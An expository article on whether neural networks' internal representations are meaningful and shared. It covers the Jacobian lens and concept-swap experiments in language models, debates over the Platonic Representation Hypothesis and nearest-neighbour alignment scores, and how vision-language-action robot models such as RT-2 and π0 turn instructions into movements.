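Single neurons can be misleading even without superposition. Even when a layer has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, its features may not line up with individual neurons.

Imagine that a layer outputs (2, 1), where the first number measures how red an object is and the second how round. The next layer reads the redness with the weights (1, 0) and gets 2. Now replace the output with the sum and difference of the two numbers, (3, 1), and change the next layer's weights to (½, ½). It computes ½ × 3 + ½ × 1, which is again 2. Neither number measures redness any more, but nothing later in the network has changed. In general, for any invertible matrix M,

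W h = (W M⁻¹)(M h)

so a layer can output Mh in place of h if the next layer's weights W absorb the inverse. Training that looks only at the output can't tell the two networks apart.

This freedom affects similarities between vectors as well as individual neurons. Suppose that "dog" is at (1, 1) and "truck" is at (1, −1), so they are at right angles and their cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply the first number by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10, the network behaves exactly as before, but the vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1) and their similarity rises to 0.98. This effect could in principle distort comparisons of similarity, such as the one between BERT's colour words and human colour space. Linear probes are safer, because a probe can absorb the inverse of M just as the next layer does.

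Real networks have less freedom than this. ReLU acts on each number separately, so if the numbers are mixed before it, the next layer generally can't undo the mixing. This is some reason to treat individual neurons as natural units, and it may be why the ones in CLIP were so readable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) identifies another limit, which applies to the vector that passes between layers. Most current language models rescale this vector to a standard length before each layer reads it. A stretch along one axis changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and the next layer can't correct for this. It can fully correct only for rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, all of which preserve angles. Similarities between vectors at those points in the network are therefore meaningful, even though the individual numbers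 still aren't. The paper also reports that a single rotation roughly maps one model's word directions onto another's.

A claim that a network represents redness should be about a direction in its activation space and the effects of that direction. The lack of a single activation that rises and falls with redness is very weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

### The Jacobian lens

Arbitrary axes also make it hard to follow a concept from layer to layer. A language model's last layer has a fixed vector for each word, and the word's score is the inner product of that vector with the final activation. The logit lens applies the same vectors to activations in earlier layers to find out which words they resemble. This assumes that all layers use the same axes.

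The Jacobian lens drops that assumption. Adding a small change δ to the activation at an earlier layer alters the final activation by about Jδ, where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix listing how strongly each final number responds to each earlier one. The word's score changes by

u · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

Among all changes of the same small size, the one that raises the score most points along

v = Jᵀu

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the layers in between swap the axes and double one of them, so that J sends (a, b) to (2b, a). If u for "dog" is (1, 0), then v is (0, 2). Adding 0.1 to b raises the score for "dog" by 0.2, while adding 0.1 to a does nothing. The logit lens would use (1, 0) instead of v, so it would read a when the score depends on b.

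Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. J varies with context, so they averaged it over 1,000 prompts, including effects on words later in the text. The averaged v is the direction that tends to make the model produce a word at some point, if there is occasion for it. J-space is their name for the set of activations that a few of these directions can combine to form.

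Different lenses can lead to opposite conclusions. Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 a picture of a dog on grass through their adapter. Under the logit lens, the parts of the image that show the dog began to match the word "dog" only in the middle layers, which would suggest that the language model identifies the dog itself. Under the Jacobian lens, they matched "dog" from layer 12 of 78, while the grass matched "grass". Partly for this reason, Lee and colleagues attribute the concepts to the image encoder and the adapter. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the Jacobian lens to vision-language models in general, with separate averages for the image encoder and the language model because image patches and words have different effects.

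### Changing a spider into an ant

The lens provides a direction for each word, so researchers can replace one concept with another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how far the activation extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts without changing the rest of the activation. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

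On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model first represents "spider" and then uses it to compute the number, and it is evidence against the trivial explanation that the "spider" direction already contained some of "8".

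A result like this supports Piantadosi and Hill's view that concepts consist largely of their relations to other concepts, because changing one concept changed what the model inferred from it. The result does not explain what connects "spider" with actual spiders.

The Jacobian lens is defined by its effect on words, so its directions would be expected to influence what the model reports. Their role in silent reasoning is more informative, and others have found it too. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and to indicate others that aren't there, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some of the readouts, and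 found few meaningful ones in the first third of the layers.

### Readable but not used

A probe or a lens can find information that the network doesn't use for its task. Suppose a layer outputs (2, 1) and the rest of the network uses only the first number. A probe trained to recover the second number will work perfectly, even though changing that number would never change the network's output.

Gurnee and colleagues found a subtler case in a working model. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with one of several tasks, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens each time. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and it could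 still tell when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results for eight passages followed the same pattern.

To continue a Spanish text, the model must be using information about the text's language that lies outside the two directions the researchers swapped. A failed intervention is therefore evidence that the model doesn't use a particular direction for a particular task, not that it lacks the concept.

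The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. It broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters the line already contains, but no numbers appeared in the lens as it did this. When researchers asked it how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. The swap did not change where the model broke the line.

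The same standard applies to the probe that recovered human colour coordinates from BERT. To show that BERT uses a concept of colour to make predictions, someone would have to move "violet" towards "olive" inside the network and find that its predictions about violet things changed to match.

### One concept or many fragments

Even when a direction affects the output, it may be only one of several unconnected pieces of a concept. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) argues that this is common in networks trained in the usual way, by many small adjustments. The paper calls the result a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores what should be one piece of knowledge in several disconnected places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another.

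Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures. These produced nearly identical pictures but worked differently inside. In the evolved skull network, changing a single parameter could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with the parts of a skull.

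Two networks can produce the same outputs in every observed case and still respond differently when someone intervenes on their internal states. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between two kinds of equivalence. Behavioural tests can't reveal the difference, however many questions they contain. This problem is separate from the effect of changing a layer's axes, which can make a well-organised network look disorganised.

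A language model might correctly answer questions about red apples and red cars while using two unrelated mechanisms for "red". It would then pass tests of the concept without having a concept in the usual sense of a single, reusable idea. However, drawing one picture is a very different task from learning a language, and storing "red" once is more useful for a network that has to use it in millions of sentences.

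The swaps can test this in large models. Gurnee and colleagues used the same swap, from "France" to "China", on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swapping produced the right answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. For countries, at least, several processes seem to use the same representation. The failures could mean that other concepts are more fragmented, or that no single lens direction captures them well.

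### What a list of features leaves out

All these tools assume that an activation's content is a few directions, each present to some degree. But the lens directions active at one time, typically about 25, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues also obtained vectors for whole concepts by asking the model to talk about each one, then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder when both were adjusted to the same size.

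Size is thus a poor guide to importance, and the model also uses the other 90% or more. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every token over a wide range of layers reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but it still classified the mood of a text, extracted answers from passages and did well on multiple-choice questions. Some of the information behind these abilities may consist of features without one-word names, which an SAE could find, and some may not divide into a few features.

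Some content, such as the days of the week, isn't linear in the usual sense. A network can place the seven days around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, so that moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found circles like this in two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, along with evidence that the models use them to calculate with days. An SAE could rewrite the circle as seven separate features, one for each day. A list of those features would leave out the fact that Tuesday follows Monday, which is encoded in how the directions are arranged. On a view like Piantadosi and Hill's, that arrangement makes up most of the meaning of "Tuesday".

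A list also doesn't record which concepts belong together. If a lens shows "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball", the scene could contain a red cube and a blue ball, or a blue cube and a red ball. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their readouts and suspect that the model combines concepts in ways the lens doesn't capture.

They also suggest that words have a special place in the J-space because words are a language model's only output, and that a model that generates images might develop a visual counterpart. If so, a tool built around vocabulary could miss much of what sensorimotor grounding would add. For example, the lens has no single word to display for how tightly to hold a paper cup.

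## Do networks trained on images, text and actions arrive at the same representation?

If networks trained on text, images or robot movements all arranged concepts in the same way, a text-only model would have learned much of what the others learned about the world. Researchers test this by comparing networks that were trained separately. They find similarities, but how strong these look depends on how fine-grained the comparison is.

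### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know objects only from their shadows on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events that both record are the objects.

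Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge on the same representation. Fewer representations work well across many tasks than on a single task, so networks trained on many tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which should keep large networks from each developing a different complicated one. These reasons make convergence plausible, but several simple representations could still work equally well.

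There is also a mathematical argument, which applies to an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging which observations tend to occur close together. Under certain conditions, the best such network gives two observations a and b vectors whose inner product is, up to a constant,

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose that cups are present at 1% of moments, saucers at 1%, and both at 0.5%. If cups and saucers were unrelated, they would coincide at only 0.01% of moments, so the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If every object also had exactly one picture and one word, the same probabilities would hold for pictures and for words. A network trained on either would arrive at 3.9.

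Real pictures and words don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse and that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", so they expect networks to converge only as far as their data contain the same information. In the favourable case of colour, they arranged colours by how often they occurred together in photographs, and the result roughly matched both human colour perception and the arrangement in text-only models.

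For grounding, the most important implication that Huh et al. draw in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that a language model could be partly grounded in vision without ever receiving an image. Pairing images with text would then mainly make learning faster. They compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. They answer that the person could not do so immediately but would quickly learn to match the shapes to ones already known by touch. In Patel and Pavlick's experiments with rotated colours and directions, GPT-3 similarly needed only a few examples to connect its existing structure to new codes.

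The hypothesis is vague about what the shared model would contain. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used photographs with captions. The vision model turns each photograph into a vector, and the language model does the same with each caption. For each item, they listed the k nearest photographs and the k nearest captions, and calculated

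score = (number of items on both lists) / k

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours that two networks share, averaged over all items. It is 1 if the networks give every item the same k neighbours. For two unrelated networks and n items, it averages k/(n − 1).

Suppose there are six photographs with captions, showing a dog, a wolf, a cat, a car, a van and a bus.

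| Item | Two nearest photographs, closest first | Two nearest captions, closest first | Score at k = 2 | Score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 | 0 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Car | van, bus | van, bus | 1 | 1 |
| Van | bus, car | car, bus | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | van, car | van, car | 1 | 1 |

The average is 1 at k = 2 but 0.67 at k = 1. To score 1 at k = 2, both networks only have to separate animals from vehicles. At k = 1, they also have to place the dog closer to the same animal, either the wolf or the cat.

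Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each in the two models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. More detailed captions also raised the score. The highest score in their main comparison was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated networks. They leave open whether this indicates poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

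The result depends on their choice of measure. They first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once, and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also counts how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### Scores that rise with network size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated, so a higher score for larger models doesn't necessarily mean that their representations are more alike.

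One cause of chance similarity between networks is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. With many dimensions and few items, even random vectors show some similarity. For CKA, this similarity grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance, with 144 pairs for two 12-layer networks and 1,600 for two 40-layer networks.

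To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions among the photographs and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They then find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = max[ (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore share more neighbours with vision models, and the size of the networks doesn't explain it. However, the distances between those neighbours did not match across the models.

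Gröger and colleagues propose the weaker hypothesis that networks converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the overall shape of the space. They name it after Aristotle and present it as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

### What happens with millions of photographs

With only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. In the example with six photographs, the dog's neighbours were a wolf and a cat because there was no other dog. If we added a hundred more dogs, the two nearest photographs might show dogs in the same pose, while the two nearest captions might mention the same breed. The dog's score at k = 2 could then fall from 1 to 0, although both networks would still separate dogs from vehicles.

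In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real data. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for each item's neighbours in much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours, k, was always one hundredth of the number of items. That is about 10 neighbours out of 1,024, but 150,000 out of 15 million. A list of 150,000 neighbours can include every photograph of a dog, whatever its breed or pose. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original score mostly measured overlap between broad categories.

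A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what unrelated networks would get with 15 million items. But identical representations would share neighbours in a collection of any size. Most of the matches that remained in the larger collections were also near-duplicates the researchers' filter had missed, such as two crops of the same picture.

The score doesn't always fall sharply as a collection grows. Under the same test at k = 1, the score between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed at 0.59 to 0.62, and the score between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed at 0.35 to 0.45. These are easy comparisons because each pair shares a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP's image network are a fairer control because their recipes differ. Their score was lower, but it fell by at most half over a range of collection sizes where the score between text and images fell about fiftyfold.

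Poor captions don't explain the result either. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write descriptions of about 500 words for a million images. These descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew. The researchers found the same pattern when they paired language models with video and sound.

In their calibration study, Gröger and colleagues call the nearest-neighbour score local, but ten neighbours out of 1,024 cover about 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues therefore think the similarity that remained after calibration is also at the level of broad categories.

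To study the finer structure, the researchers used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and representational similarity analysis, the same method that compared BERT's colour words with human colour space. The vision models' rankings of which photographs were most alike had a correlation of about 0.82 for models from different families and 0.95 within a family. The correlation between vision and language models was only 51–58% as high as among vision models. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to about 100–250 words. The match was better when the researchers kept only the three main directions of variation in each model (0.75) than when they kept all of them (0.55). Each model used the remaining directions consistently, so they weren't noise.

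Vision and language models share some structure within categories, even though the collapse at k = 10 shows that they rarely give an item the same few nearest neighbours out of millions of candidates. Within single classes, the correlation between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level among vision models. For the average positions of whole classes, the correlation was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models. By this measure, the models matched almost as well on the order within a class as on how the classes relate to each other.

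### Stronger models and multiple captions

The hypothesis predicts that stronger language models will match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues checked this for 55 language models on the original 1,024 items, focusing on those that outperform the strongest model in the 2024 study. They extended the old trend line to these newer models and tested how well it predicted their scores.

Whether newer language models follow the trend depends on how their strength is measured. When it was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the models' alignment scores levelled off, and the trend line predicted those scores less accurately than their average did. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued, explaining 30% and 49% of the variation, but recent models do so well on these measures that the results no longer separate them clearly. Models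 without later fine-tuning levelled off too, so fine-tuning isn't the cause. The comparison kept the vision model fixed. Larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result, but better vision models might still raise the limit.

Another problem is that a photograph can have many correct captions, and a caption can fit many photographs. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and another with 12 generated images for each text. The nearest-neighbour scores fell as they added captions or images, which they regard as a weakness of the measure. When one caption has twelve pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may be the other eleven, while the caption's nearest neighbour is a caption for a different picture. Scores stayed stable when the researchers treated the twelve as one item and set the size of each neighbourhood by distance.

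In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) trained a linear map between the vectors of a vision model and a language model, and measured how well it predicted the vectors of new items. Averaging the vectors of several captions for one photograph improved the predictions, up to about ten captions. Averaging generated images had a similar effect, but averaging captions of other photographs didn't help.

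These results are compatible because averaging captions removes their individual peculiarities, whereas listing them separately adds candidates that make the neighbour count less reliable. A fitted map can also use only the directions that two models share, while a neighbour count depends on all of them.

He and colleagues also found that when people compared two pictures generated from the same text, the one they preferred was easier to predict from the text. They take this as evidence that the models share fine distinctions. But people may have rejected a picture because it lacked an object mentioned in the text, which is a coarse difference. In the same study, removing objects from photographs lowered the match, while turning photographs grey made no significant difference.

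### Carrying a word's direction into another network

These measures compare representations without changing them, so they can't show whether the shared structure affects what the networks do. Murphy and Brostow tested this using the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They checked whether a direction from one network would work in another.

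Two networks don't use the same axes, so the direction has to be translated. For words that both networks have, Murphy and Brostow took the vectors a from one network and b from the other and found the rotation R (possibly including a reflection) that minimises

Σ ‖R a − b‖²

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't stretch the space to force a match.

Suppose the first network has "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1), and the second has them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), maps both words from the first network to the second. If "elephant" is at (0.6, 0.8) in the first network, its predicted position in the second is (−0.8, 0.6). Comparing this with its actual position tests whether the rotation also works for a word that wasn't used to find it.

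The receiving network was Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters. Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation on 1,446 words, excluding the objects used in the test. They took the "elephant" direction from a language model, subtracted the "dog" direction and rotated the result. They gave Qwen3-VL an image of two dog photographs side by side, added the rotated vector to the parts of its internal representation covering one half, and asked the model what was in each half.

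Qwen3-VL named the new object only in the altered half of the photograph in 92% of tests. The rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL's own direction for the object, 90% with an actual photograph of the object, 0.05% with no change, and zero when the rotation came from mismatched words. These results combine four source models, three trained only on text and one, Gemma-3-12B, also trained on images. When the researchers altered the whole photograph, the rate was 87% for all four sources and 91% for the text-only ones.

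The paper also gives a different 92% figure, for transfers between language models. A rotated direction should have the right side effects as well as the right main effect. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". On these side effects, rotation did 92% as well as the best linear map, which can also stretch the space.

To test whether the added vector changes how Qwen3-VL processes the photograph or only makes it say "elephant", Murphy and Brostow asked questions about the object's attributes that didn't involve its name. The answers fit the new object on 74% of questions with the added vector and 6% without it. The vector worked less often on unrelated photographs (38%) and plain grey images (26%) than on photographs of the old object, so its effect depends partly, but not entirely, on the image.

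It is less clear how much the experiment shows about what text-only models know. With GloVe vectors, which come from simple word co-occurrence statistics, the rate on whole photographs was still 51%. Qwen3-VL had also learned from images paired with text, so it already connected "elephant" with pictures of elephants. The rotation only had to match the word to the right direction in Qwen3-VL.

### Image classifiers that never received text

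To rule out the influence of paired text, Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers. These networks take a photograph and output a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which are identified to the network only by number. The researchers used the names of nearly 600 classes to fit a rotation between each classifier and each of 23 language models, then tested each rotation on 120 other classes.

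Adding a language model's rotated direction to a photograph's representation raised the matching class's score by 3.10 on a natural-log scale, relative to the average of the other classes, which multiplies its odds by about 20. Conversely, adding a classifier's vector to a language model's representation raised the matching word's score by 3.11. The average effect was positive for all 437 pairs of networks, and rotation produced 84–85% of the effect of the best linear map.

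The receiving network's own vector for the same class or word produced increases of 13.5 in the classifiers and 15.7 in the language models. The rotated vector had only 23% and 20% of that effect, respectively. The rotation is much better at finding the right kind of thing than the exact class. In the classifiers, about two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. After subtracting this shared part, the intended class scored higher than all the related classes in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

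People also chose these classifiers' 1,000 classes, which already had names, and decided which photographs belonged in each. However, the labels didn't show which classes resemble one another, so the network had to learn from the photographs that one breed of dog looks more like another than like a bus. The experiment is therefore evidence that pictures and text give rise to similar relations between categories that people supplied, but not that the networks would find those categories on their own.

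DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels. Murphy and Brostow trained a linear classifier on top of each so that they could apply the Jacobian lens. The resulting directions shared fewer neighbours with those of language models (0.14) than directions from networks with random layers did (0.17), although the DINO networks' activations matched those of language models to some degree. Murphy and Brostow conclude that aligned directions seem to require training the whole network to produce meaningful categories, which in their experiments always came from people.

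### Broad categories and fine details

Murphy and Brostow present their results as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and Koepke and colleagues think the evidence for it is weak, but the two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

Koepke and colleagues compare individual photographs and captions, and their strictest test counts a match only when two networks give the same nearest neighbour out of millions. Murphy and Brostow compare directions for whole words and classes, averaged over many contexts. "Dog" and "elephant" are broad categories, and Koepke and colleagues also find that vision and language models match at that level. In both studies, the match weakens for finer distinctions, as the related classes in the classifier test show.

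A direction can also pass the naming test without being accurate in every dimension. To change the answer from "dog" to "elephant", it only has to raise the score of "elephant" more than the scores of the alternatives. This may be why a rotated vector can succeed in 92% of naming tests with Qwen3-VL while having less than a quarter of the full effect in the classifiers. Differences between the receiving networks could also contribute.

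A test combining the two approaches would translate finer directions, such as the one from a sitting dog to a running dog or from one breed to another. If these translated as well as the direction for "elephant", the networks would share more than broad categories.

Broad categories may often be enough for grounding. Someone can use "dog" correctly without judging which of two dog photographs is more like a third. But Ramidi and Scharp's argument that shared structure amounts to grounding is strongest if someone can match words to images without being given any of the pairs. Murphy and Brostow used hundreds or thousands of known pairs to find their rotations. Koepke and colleagues note that attempts without such pairs have succeeded only in restricted settings, for example with 100 classes of images.

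### An agent trained only to act

Huh and colleagues (2024) did not find convergence in robotics comparable to what they found elsewhere, partly because robot hardware is slow and expensive, which limits the amount and variety of data. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) avoided this problem by using a simulated agent in a simple world called BabyAI.

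The agent moves around a small grid containing balls, boxes and keys of different colours. It receives an instruction such as "pick up the blue key" and an image of its surroundings, then chooses one of six actions, such as turning left or going forward. It learned by imitating 10,000 demonstrations from a program that can solve every task. The part of the network that reads instructions started with no knowledge of language, so its vectors were shaped only by training to predict the right action. Ten versions of the network, trained from different starting points, succeeded about 85–95% of the time, depending on the task.

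Milano and Nolfi turned each of the 108 possible instructions into a vector and compared its nearest neighbours with those in six models trained on text or on images with text. With 15 neighbours, the overlap score was 0.66 to 0.70 for Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and the vision-language model BLIP, 0.35 for BERT and 0.31 for CLIP, compared with 0.13 for random vectors. The abstract gives somewhat higher figures for the best four models than the detailed results do. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared semantic structures.

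The instructions themselves give a reason for doubt. Milano and Nolfi don't make the following calculation, but it needs only their vocabulary. There are six verb phrases ("go to", "move towards", "pick up", "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid"), three objects and six colours:

6 × 3 × 6 = 108

"Go to the red ball" shares two of its three parts with 12 other instructions, of which 5 differ only in the verb phrase, 2 only in the object and 5 only in the colour. It shares one part with another 45 instructions and none with 50.

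Two models could rank instructions only by how many parts they share, without any information about balls or movement, and break ties at random. At k = 15, each list would contain the same 12 instructions plus 3 drawn at random from the next 45. The lists would share 12.2 of 15 items on average, a score of 0.81. At k = 1, each list would contain one of the 12 at random, so the two would match one time in 12.

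| k | Agent compared with Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and BLIP | Two models that only count shared parts (calculated) | Agent compared with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Shared words alone could therefore produce as much overlap as Milano and Nolfi found, or more, though this doesn't prove that they did. A real model may give verbs more weight than colours, for example, and two models that weight words differently would share fewer neighbours. But random vectors are too easy a comparison, because they ignore the wording entirely. The low scores for CLIP and BERT show that a model can process the same words and still end up with quite a different arrangement.

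The six verb phrases allow a better test because some of them describe the same behaviour in different words. "Go to" and "move towards" are one task, and "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid" are another. An agent that represented instructions by the behaviour they require should place "go to the red ball" closest to "move towards the red ball", and a language model that represented the phrases by their meaning might do the same. If both did this consistently, their nearest neighbours would match for more than half of the instructions. The score at k = 1 was at most 0.07, so at least one of the two models in each comparison does not arrange the instructions this way.

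## Do robot models connect words to actions?

Milano and Nolfi's agent only had to choose among six ready-made actions. A robot arm has to move its gripper by particular amounts in particular directions, but an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" doesn't specify those amounts. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has to work them out from the instruction and the camera images.

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

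Most VLAs begin as vision-language models trained on images and text from the web. Researchers then train them on demonstrations, typically recordings of a person steering the robot through a task, paired with an instruction describing the task. At each moment of a demonstration, training raises the probability the model assigns to the person's next movement. The loss measures how well the model imitates the person, not whether the robot completes the task.

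When the trained model controls a robot, it repeats the same steps until the task ends:

1. The model turns patches of the camera images and the words of the instruction into vectors.
2. Through attention, "cup" can affect how the model processes the patches that show a cup.
3. The model outputs a movement, or a short series of movements.
4. The robot carries it out, and the cameras take new images.

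Designs differ most in how the model outputs a movement. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, outputs movements as if they were text. It describes each movement with eight numbers. One indicates whether to end the task, three give the gripper's change in position, three give its rotation, and one gives how far the gripper extends. RT-2 divides the range of each number, except the one for ending the task, into 256 equal bins.

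Suppose the range for position is −10 to +10 cm, which makes each bin about 0.08 cm wide. A forward movement of 2 cm falls into bin

⌊(2 + 10) / 20 × 256⌋ = ⌊153.6⌋ = 153

By the same calculation, 1 cm downwards is 115 and no movement is 128. If the gripper moves 2 cm forward and 1 cm down without rotating, and is at the top of its own range, the whole movement becomes

1 153 128 115 128 128 128 255

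The model predicts these numbers one token at a time, with the same loss as for words. The robot's software then converts 153 back to the middle of its bin, 1.99 cm. If the correct number is 153, the loss counts 154 and 20 as equally wrong, so the model has to learn from the data that neighbouring numbers mean similar movements. The method is also slow. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three movements per second.

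Physical Intelligence's *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) avoided bins by adding a separate movement module, called the "action expert", to a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The action expert has about 300 million parameters and processes only joint angles and movements, but it receives information about the images and the instruction through attention. It outputs 50 consecutive movements at once as decimal numbers, which allows π0 to control a robot at up to 50 movements per second.

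The action expert produces these numbers by flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement in small steps. During training, the researchers mix a demonstrated movement A with noise ε:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The action expert receives the mixture and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the movement A. For example, if the movement is 2 cm and the noise is −1, the mixture at τ = 0.25 is −0.25 and the direction is 3. To generate a new movement, the model starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps. At each step it computes the direction again and adds a tenth of it. If the direction stayed at 3, ten steps of 0.3 would lead from −1 to 2.

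Flow matching is useful when several movements would work. If the gripper can pass a bottle on the left or on the right, a model that outputs the average of the demonstrations would steer it into the bottle. A flow-matching model can generate either movement, depending on the random noise it starts from.

In *π0.5*, the successor to π0, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined both methods. They trained the model on discrete action tokens first and added the action expert in a later stage. π0.5 also writes down what it will do next. Given a general task such as cleaning a kitchen, it outputs a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert then receives the subtask in place of the original instruction:

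P(movement, subtask | images, instruction) = P(subtask | images, instruction) × P(movement | images, subtask)

π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In the first training stage, only 2.4% of its examples came from mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest included data from other robots, and images and questions from the web.

### "Move coke can to Taylor Swift"

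RT-2 made VLAs widely known in 2023, largely because it could follow instructions about things that weren't in its robot data. Thirteen robots had collected the demonstrations in an office kitchen over 17 months, with instructions that covered a few skills, such as picking up objects, knocking them over and opening drawers. RT-2 could sometimes move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, although none of those instructions mentioned her.

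Brohan and colleagues built versions of RT-2 from two vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, and ran about 6,000 trials. They mainly compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller network that had the same robot data but no vision-language training. For instructions that went beyond the robot data, they tested the models one after another under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

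| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion parameters) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the training data | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Unseen objects, easier | 31 | 70 | 84 |
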